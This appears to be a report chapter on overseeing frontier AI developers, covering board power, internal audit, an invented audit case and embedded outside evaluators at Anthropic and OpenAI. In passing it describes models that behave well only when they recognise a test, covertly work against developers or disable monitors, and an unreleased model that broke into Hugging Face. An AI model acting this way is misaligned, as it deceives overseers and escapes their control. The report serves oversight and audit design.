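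One reading of the episode is that formal power is worthless against staff and capital. The directors had every legal right they needed but lost within days, and a better-drafted charter wouldn't have stopped employees from leaving. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in The Economist in 2024, arguing that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

The other reading is that this board failed to explain itself. It asked hundreds of people to give up a leader they liked and, for many of them, a great deal of money, and gave them one vague sentence as the reason. Had the directors prepared a written case, told Microsoft beforehand and lined up a successor whom the staff respected, some employees would surely have stayed. Even a small number would have weakened the threat, which depended on nearly everyone leaving together.

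The second reading better explains why the collapse was so fast, but it doesn't rule out the first. Even if the board had explained itself very well, the share sale would still have been in danger and Microsoft's offer would still have been open. Nobody knows whether a well-prepared board would have won, and no frontier developer's board has tried since.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is also harder for a board than delaying a launch. Staff are much less likely to walk out over an eight-week delay, and OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models since the 2023 episode and, according to Kolter, met no resistance. The episode is therefore weak evidence that boards lack power over individual launches, but much stronger evidence that directors can't count on being able to remove an executive who ignores them.

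Anthropic's directors would also face financial pressure that doesn't depend on investors' votes. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and some of the company's suppliers also help to finance it. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The suppliers may never use these terms as leverage, and one short delay would hardly matter. But if the board held back a major model for a year, the company could earn too little revenue to qualify for the funding it needs for its computers.

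## Internal audit that reports to the board

Even directors who are protected from removal get most of their information about safety from the executives they oversee. Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, gives them a second source. Internal audit is independent of management and usually reports to the board through an audit committee.

Suppose a developer relies on a filter that stops its model from answering questions about making pathogens. The safety team builds and maintains the filter, and a red team attacks it to see what gets through. An outside evaluator may also test the model. It is more independent than any employee, but it usually sees only what the developer agrees to show it. Internal auditors examine the process around the filter, checking whether the red team attacked the version customers use and whether the person who approved the launch saw the results.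 If an engineer later switches the filter off by mistake, the red team would have no reason to notice, however good its testing was.

People also use "internal audit" for any check a company carries out on itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term only for the independent unit that reports to the board. Engineers who review a model for the head of research are doing internal audit in the loose sense, but the directors will hear only what the head of research passes on.

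### Schuett's argument

Schuett posted the article in 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later accepted it. Much of it concerns tests for dangerous abilities, which can mislead a company. Staff may not think to test for a particular ability. Laboratory results may poorly predict how the model behaves with real users. The people who run tests during training often also build the model and want to release it, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying score. Most tests record what a model does but not why, so a model could pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

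An auditor can help with each of these. Schuett suggests comparing the company's list of tests with other developers' lists, and checking how far results generalise by using early ones to predict later ones. Auditors can also attend the meetings where staff interpret the scores, so that they can challenge a convenient reading. Checking for deception is harder because the auditors would have to run experiments on the model themselves.

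Internal audit can also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When a framework calls for a pause if safeguards are inadequate, everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that they are adequate. People can fill in every form without properly assessing the safeguards, and auditors are more likely to discover this by interviewing them than by reading the forms.

The board benefits from two kinds of report. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett uses the 2023 crisis at OpenAI as a cautionary example but concedes that it is hard to know what an audit unit would have changed. If auditors had found that staff weren't following the safety processes described to the board, the directors would at least have had written evidence to show employees.

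Schuett grants three limits. One is that audits take up senior researchers' time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and added weeks or months. Schuett argues that such delays can also serve the developer, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a demonstration. That example is weak, because investors were reacting to a disappointing product and might have punished a late one just as severely.

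Managers can also capture an audit unit through informal influence, even when it is formally independent. The benefits depend on the auditors' skill and willingness to look for problems, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

### How to set one up

Schuett left the practical design to others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the main design choices, starting with what to audit.

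Audits of the model itself check whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound and whether the safeguards withstand attack. They examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a launch and go out of date as soon as someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary technology auditors can do much of this work and the results stay valid longer, but even an audit showing that the company would detect an attack doesn't show how much damage the model could do.

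Audits of governance check who makes decisions and whether warnings reach them. They are cheap because auditors mostly read minutes and interview people, but a company can keep good minutes while its controls fail. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it failed to patch a known flaw that attackers then used. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three levels. Their sample plan allows 100 working days each for audits of cyber-capability tests and safety filters, and 80 for incident response. The total of 280 days is more than one auditor works in a year, so even a small programme needs several people.

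The company must next choose between employing its own auditors and hiring an outside firm. In-house auditors know the systems, remember last year's problems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm can start quickly and brings trained auditors, but it knows less about the company and needs access to very sensitive material. If it also sells consulting to the developer, it has a reason to please management. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This takes more coordination, and the two groups can lose track of who is responsible for a finding.

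A company can change how much of its internal audit it outsources as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then combined outside and in-house auditors, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. The signatories of the White House accord may also have to start with outside help to meet the December deadline that Stan reported.

Auditors normally expect to see everything, which at a frontier developer could include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. But if the company withholds technical material, the auditors can say little about the model. If it also withholds incident records and interviews, they can confirm that a rule exists but can't tell whether anyone follows it.

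Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the most sensitive material in a "clean room", on computers that can't copy it or connect to outside networks. Access can also be limited by time and volume, as it was when Apollo Research, a safety organisation, examined the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. Many checks need less access. For example, an auditor can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and released versions of a model to confirm that they match, without seeing the weights.

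Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite one major frontier release roughly every 110 days, so three models could come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they take weeks of work from the same engineers who run the safety tests. After an incident, a rapid review can give a more limited answer in six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously and interrupt engineers much less, but they are expensive to set up, and someone has to verify that the software works. A sensible developer would automate what it can, audit governance annually, and save extra audits for events such as a model crossing a risk threshold.

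Gomez and colleagues assume that internal audit reports to the board. This arrangement requires directors to approve the audit plan, meet the auditors privately and protect their budget. At the telecoms company WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, instead reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was directing an accounting fraud. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit that would expose it, but her team carried on, partly at night, and took its findings to the chair of the board's audit committee. In June 2002, WorldCom announced that it had misreported $3.8 billion, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The audit succeeded because Cooper was willing to defy her boss, which a company shouldn't count on.

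### One promise, audited from start to finish

In this invented example, Joe Marsh runs evaluations at an AI developer and Ana Duarte is its chief risk officer. The company's safety framework states "no release before dangerous-capability tests are complete". The board's safety committee asks Lena Ortiz, the head of internal audit, whether the company kept that promise over the past year.

Staff could read "release" and "complete" in the promise in several ways, so Ortiz agrees on the criterion with Marsh and Duarte before looking at any records. A release is any new or updated model that customers can use. Testing is complete when all 12 tests on the framework's list have finished on the exact version customers will get, and Duarte has ruled on the results. Settling this first prevents a later argument about whether a bad result counts.

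Marsh's team keeps a register that lists 18 releases. Ortiz doesn't rely on it, because a release that went out without the tests might also be missing from the register. The auditors go through the logs of the servers that answer customers' requests and find 23 releases. That is few enough to check every one, so they compare the dates and fingerprints.

| Result | On the register | Missing from it | Total |
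|---|---|---|---|
| Tests complete before release | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| One test finished after release | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests run on an earlier version | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No tests run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All releases | 18 | 5 | 23 |

The true figure is four failures in 23 releases, or about 17%, and one of them is a model that nobody tested. An auditor who trusted the register would have reported one late test in 18 releases. Ortiz tells Marsh about the untested model the same day. His team tests it within a week and finds that it stays below the danger threshold.

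Dates don't show whether a test was done well, so the auditors randomly pick 40 of the 264 test records from the 22 tested releases and read the raw logs with an outside specialist. In three of the 40, a time limit stopped the test early, and the scoring software counted the unfinished tasks as failures by the model. This made the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it may have been. At that rate, about 20 of the 264 tests would have the same fault, but the sample is small, so the true number could be from about five to about fifty.

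The auditors then look for causes. All five unregistered releases were updates that an engineer had labelled "minor". Updates with that label skip both the register and the launch check, and nobody had defined "minor". The test was late because the chief executive's office brought a launch forward by a week and forgot to tell the biology testers.

Ortiz rates the finding "high", the second most serious of four grades. Ruth Hale, the head of research, argues for "medium" because nothing bad happened. Ortiz keeps the rating because the control failed and the company was lucky, but prints Hale's objection beside it. The top grade, "critical", would require evidence that a dangerous model had reached customers.

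Tom Beck, the head of operations, has 30 days to make the servers block any model without a complete test record. Marsh has 60 days to correct the scoring and rerun the faulty tests for models still on sale. Until both have finished, Duarte checks every launch by hand.

Daniel Frost, the chief executive, sees a draft so he can correct factual errors, and the committee receives a list of the changes he requested. The two-page report to the directors lists the four failures, the faulty scoring, the rating, and an owner and date for each repair. One director remembers that the company publicly claimed to have kept its testing promise all year, and the committee tells Frost to correct the claim.

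After 90 days, the auditors try to launch an untested dummy model, and the servers block it. All seven releases since the audit have complete records. But one of 20 new test logs again shows a test that stopped early but was counted as finished. Ortiz closes Beck's part of the finding and leaves open Marsh's part, which the committee sees marked as a month overdue.

### What audits of financial controls achieved

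Nobody has yet measured how such audits affect AI safety. The best comparison is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed US companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. Internal auditors often do much of the testing.

*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (2008), by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, found that companies reporting weaknesses in their internal controls had less reliable earnings figures, and that the figures improved once auditors confirmed the repairs. A company that fixes its controls may also have replaced its finance chief, so the repairs may not explain all of the improvement.

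Follow-up also seems to matter. In *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses* (2011), a study of 214 companies, Shu Lin and colleagues found that companies whose internal auditors monitored the repair of earlier problems were less likely to report serious weaknesses. The more natural explanation is that problems get fixed when someone comes back to check, though these companies could also have been better at hiding them.

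The discouraging evidence comes from Sarah Rice and David Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), which examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had admitted to the weakness at the time, so most had gone through the annual assessment and told investors that their controls were fine.

AI developers could miss more problems than the companies Rice and Weber studied. A false figure in the accounts often comes to light eventually, which is how Rice and Weber could count the misses, but a faulty test for a dangerous ability may leave no trace until someone misuses the model.

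The cost of Section 404 drew complaints for years. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission put the average at about $2.9 million a year for companies that needed the outside auditor's opinion, falling to $2.3 million after regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the biggest risks. Peter Iliev compared small companies on either side of the size threshold in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but on balance the rule lowered their market value.

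A frontier developer could easily afford ten times the average cost, but the people who understand the tests have limited time, so the 2007 reform is the part most worth copying. An audit unit that checks a few important controls thoroughly will probably do more good than one that sends every team a long questionnaire.

### Who has one now

Alphabet and Meta have long had internal auditors who report to a board committee, and Nvidia has them too. Schuett's conclusion from public information, that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, was therefore too pessimistic about the largest parent companies. These auditors traditionally work on finance, compliance and operations, and the companies have said little about whether the auditors also examine tests for dangerous abilities. A company can truthfully say it has internal audit even if its auditors have never examined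 a model.

xAI's 2025 framework promised regular reviews of whether the company was following it, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no mention of an internal audit function to carry them out. OpenAI has said little in public about who, if anyone, does this work there.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team works to show how the company's safety methods could fail. In 2025 it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Its expert criticism is valuable, but a research team inside the company doesn't have an audit unit's independence from management.

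Anthropic's stock market listing will help only indirectly. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it. Anthropic did not claim "emerging growth company" status in its prospectus, which can exempt a newly listed company from the outside auditor's opinion for up to five years. On the usual timetable, its first full assessment under Section 404 would cover 2027. Anthropic will probably need internal auditors for that work, but the law covers only its accounts, so the board would have to extend the auditors' job to safety.

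### Can the experts stay independent?

Much of Ortiz's audit needed no knowledge of machine learning. Any competent auditor could have compared the register with the server logs, and that comparison exposed the untested model. Ortiz needed the specialist to read the test logs. Ortiz didn't attempt the even harder question of whether the 12 tests were difficult enough to reveal what the models could do. As with expert directors, most people who could answer that question have ties to a frontier developer.

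Schuett proposes hiring both career auditors who learn about AI and AI specialists who learn to audit. The specialists pose the greater risk to independence, because they may end up judging their own past work. Under the internal audit profession's standards, auditors are presumed not to be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. In AI, a year is long enough for a team to replace most of its tests, so the rule works fairly well against bias from pride in old work. It does less to prevent bias from friendships, and nothing to prevent bias from owning shares in the company, which may rise in value after every launch.

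An auditor's expected next job can also weaken their independence. Many companies rotate promising staff through internal audit for a year or two before promoting them into management. In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Margaret Christ and colleagues found that companies that did this had worse financial reporting than those with permanent auditors. A researcher who expects to rejoin Hale's department next spring will hesitate to embarrass Hale. Developers would do better to make safety audit a permanent career, with cash pay set by the board committee. Matching the value of a frontier researcher's shares in cash would be expensive, but an audit unit needs only a few such researchers.

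AI can reduce the need for specialists. A current model could read all 264 test records, and the auditors could check a sample of its conclusions. They shouldn't use the model under audit, which might miss the same problems as the tests or conceal what it finds. Using a rival's commercial model would mean sending the rival confidential logs, so an open-weight model on the company's own computers is safer.

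Even with these measures, no employee of the developer will be both expert and fully detached. The board should therefore also hear from outside experts on whether the tests are scientifically good enough. Internal auditors can make sure that those experts see the real test records and that their criticism reaches the directors unedited.

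## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the company

An internal auditor such as Lena Ortiz can tell the board whether the company ran its 12 tests, but probably not whether the tests were hard enough. Companies bring in outsiders to make that judgement. They also do so because the public has little reason to trust a company's audit of itself. Until recently, these outsiders often received a nearly finished model, tested it for a while and wrote up what they found. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of them in as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to staff, systems or documents.

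### Three jobs that share a name

People use the word "audit" for testing a model, for checking that a company follows its own safety framework, and for judging whether that framework is good enough. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

An outside team testing a model needs access to it, ideally in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The team also needs computing power, enough time, and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. It doesn't need meeting minutes or interviews, so model testing is the easiest kind of outside review to arrange. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4 and lets testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, testers examined hacking, deception, planning of laboratory work, and long tasks the model carried out alone.

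Such tests can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies models that covertly work against their developers, carries out embedded evaluations itself and so has an interest in the conclusion. But it is right about the order of events, since the model that broke in was unreleased.

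Checking compliance with a framework is closer to ordinary auditing. The auditor needs incident records, server logs, internal drafts and interviews, and may hardly use the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

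Judging whether a framework is good enough takes the most expertise. Some of this work needs no special access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, scored twelve developers on their documents. But to judge whether a danger threshold is too high, a reviewer has to see unpublished test results and understand what the model could do in practice. The reviewer also needs permission to criticise the company's assumptions, which a contract to check compliance may not give. Suppose a framework requires tests for biological weapons but not for models that disable their monitors. A company that runs every biology test on time will pass a compliance audit without anyone having checked for the second danger.

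### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic's current arrangement goes further. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving it. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that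 Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information from a report but can't veto the report.

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

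Access to Anthropic's private risk report made a difference to what METR could say. The public version, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as large but still short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a more reassuring picture than the company had.

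METR also assessed Anthropic against the company's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and followed up with a second review that anticipated changes to the report.

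Readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

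Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But METR can only report a weak control, whereas a bank examiner can order the bank to fix it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

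Gyges is right about the authority. METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it will contradict its host, though so far the two have disagreed about a risk that both consider low. Finding a danger that could delay a major release would be a much harder test.

Anthropic's other evaluators include the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic in any ordinary sense. But the two companies have partnered since 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so a damning report could hurt Accenture's sales.

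### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. They will mainly assess models during training and internal use, before any customer has them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
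| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
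| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, testing and internal use separately, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when helping to write OpenAI's code.

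METR can choose what to look for within the one training run it examines. It will have samples of the model at different stages, records of what the model did, and the alerts from OpenAI's internal monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to reassess the monitoring too. Outside testers already found gaps in it in 2026, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

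Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. It also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence, but an evaluator shouldn't have to wonder whether the company it assesses will make another offer.

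None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its terms are "not comparable" to employee-level access. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

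Critics are most concerned about access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knows something embarrassing about a launch will probably keep it to themselves, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with METR.

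OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Some restrictions are reasonable, because an evaluator who can read every message in a company could also leak them. A better rule would let any employee approach an evaluator in private, while still requiring the evaluator to keep trade secrets.

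### Redaction, delay, pay and the end of access

Both companies can make redactions, so the limits on redaction matter. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Amodei promised the same for Anthropic. Apollo, Transluce and METR can all tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University who also runs a consultancy, remains wary and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

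Apollo has an unusual rule about what it can publish from interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert. Apollo can publish this if it finds the alert in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms the account. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

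The restriction on what Transluce can disclose about internal-only models is more serious. Under these terms, Transluce couldn't tell the public about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if OpenAI never released the model. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This is the best term in any of the agreements, because it gives directors a source of information that executives can't edit.

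OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the company's principles for outside assessment is time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers, similarly, often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. That is a long time in AI, where Gomez and colleagues counted about 110 days between major releases. Customers might not learn what was wrong with a model until the next one was almost out. A shorter limit would suit problems that attackers couldn't use, such as a missed test.

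Unlike ordinary auditors, METR took no money from Anthropic for its research assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs, and METR acknowledges that several developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that refuses payment also still needs the developer's permission to do the work that made it important, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

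The company also mostly controls when the work ends. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots expire, so OpenAI could remove a difficult evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's access applies to OpenAI as well. A minimum term would help, as would a rule that a company must explain any early termination to its board and the public.

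### Illinois and the duty to have an audit

No law forced Anthropic or OpenAI to make these agreements. The White House accord calls for an external auditor by the end of December, but it is voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified it as the first state law to do so.

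California's SB 53, which the Illinois law resembles, uses the term "large frontier developer" for companies that train models with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. A university or a small start-up is unlikely to qualify. Since the audit must be independent, a developer couldn't meet the duty with an internal unit like Ortiz's.

SB 53 holds developers to their own published safety frameworks, so an audit under it checks whether a developer has followed its framework. Such an audit would have caught the four failures that Ortiz found, because the company had made a clear promise and broken it. It wouldn't do much about a weak framework, and could even encourage one, since a vague promise is harder to break. An auditor should therefore also report any promise that is too vague to check.

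How useful these audits are to people outside the company will depend on what is published. If that were only a sentence stating that the developer complied, readers couldn't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A good public summary would cover what the auditor examined, what it couldn't see, each failure it found, and whether the company had fixed it. The OpenAI pilots wouldn't amount to an audit of this kind. Transluce is assessing the quality of certain tests, and it could do that well without learning whether OpenAI had kept to its framework.

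### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for these differences. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. Brundage used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels, auditors have deeper access, examine more of the organisation and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, checking is continuous and would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Rival countries might need this level of assurance before signing an AI treaty. The upper levels need methods that don't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level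 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Transluce's six-week pilot looks like level 1. METR's work at Anthropic probably goes beyond it, given the private reports and interviews, but METR still depends on Anthropic to show it the relevant information. An auditor at level 4 would have to discover a hidden training run on its own.

The scale would stop companies from using the same word for very different amounts of checking. But a company might advertise its level without saying what the audit covered. A very thorough audit of a developer's biology tests, for example, gives no assurance about its cybersecurity.

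### When the company picks and pays

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, points out that under the White House accord a developer could hire a firm for a narrow assessment and get a favourable report, even if the same firm helped design the controls (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The accord allows this because it sets no test of independence. Desai would benefit from stricter rules that favour accredited firms like Schellman, but is right about this gap.

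Enron shows how badly things can go when a company pays its own auditor. In 2000, it paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. When a partner in Andersen's technical standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the partner off the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen staff had shredded large quantities of Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though companies still pay for their own audits.

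The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

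The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams also repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors in the new system earned more if their readings were accurate.

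Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many false readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers rather than measuring badly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better firms.

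Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

AI developers could pay into a fund that an independent body manages. That body would assign the auditor, set the fee and send a second team to repeat part of the work. These back-checks can be small. If an auditor wrongly passed one test in ten, a second team that reran 20 tests at random would have almost a nine-in-ten chance of catching at least one of those errors.

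Gujarat's factories were easier to audit than an AI company. A second team can repeat a smokestack reading, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also works better with dozens of auditors than with the handful of groups that can assess a frontier model. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The plants cut pollution partly because the regulator could punish them, whereas an AI developer may face no penalty after an honest but damning report.

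In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can't change how companies behave unless there are also measurement standards, mandatory repairs and a clear allocation of responsibility.

Paying auditors centrally wouldn't stop them from becoming friends with the people they audit. Chiodo worries about evaluators who have a desk at the company and enjoy the Friday drinks, and Edwards calls the setup a recipe for "cultural capture". Bank examiners have had this problem even though they are public officials with legal powers. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators helps, and METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every year without losing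 everyone who knows the systems.

### Missing standards, scarce experts and fast-moving models

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" safety is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass that test.

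Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to start without full standards. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one and reports publicly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses this approach, with claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". This gives the evaluator something definite to check, but the developer can avoid a subject by making no claim about it, so the evaluator should be able to add its own claims. Cotra's objection is strongest against a simple pass or fail. An evaluator can still usefully publish the evidence and explain what it can't determine.

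Disclosure is improving somewhat. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would let readers compare the access different evaluators had, even though the evaluators have no common standard for what counts as safe.

Qualified people are harder to produce than standards. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. No audit team is close to meeting that standard. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's labour and answered one question about one company. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, but makes an exception for those that search properly and can't find anyone qualified. That exception could turn the requirement into a formality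 if developers keep hiring the best evaluators. OpenAI's agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should make it a little harder for evaluators to move from assessing a company to working there.

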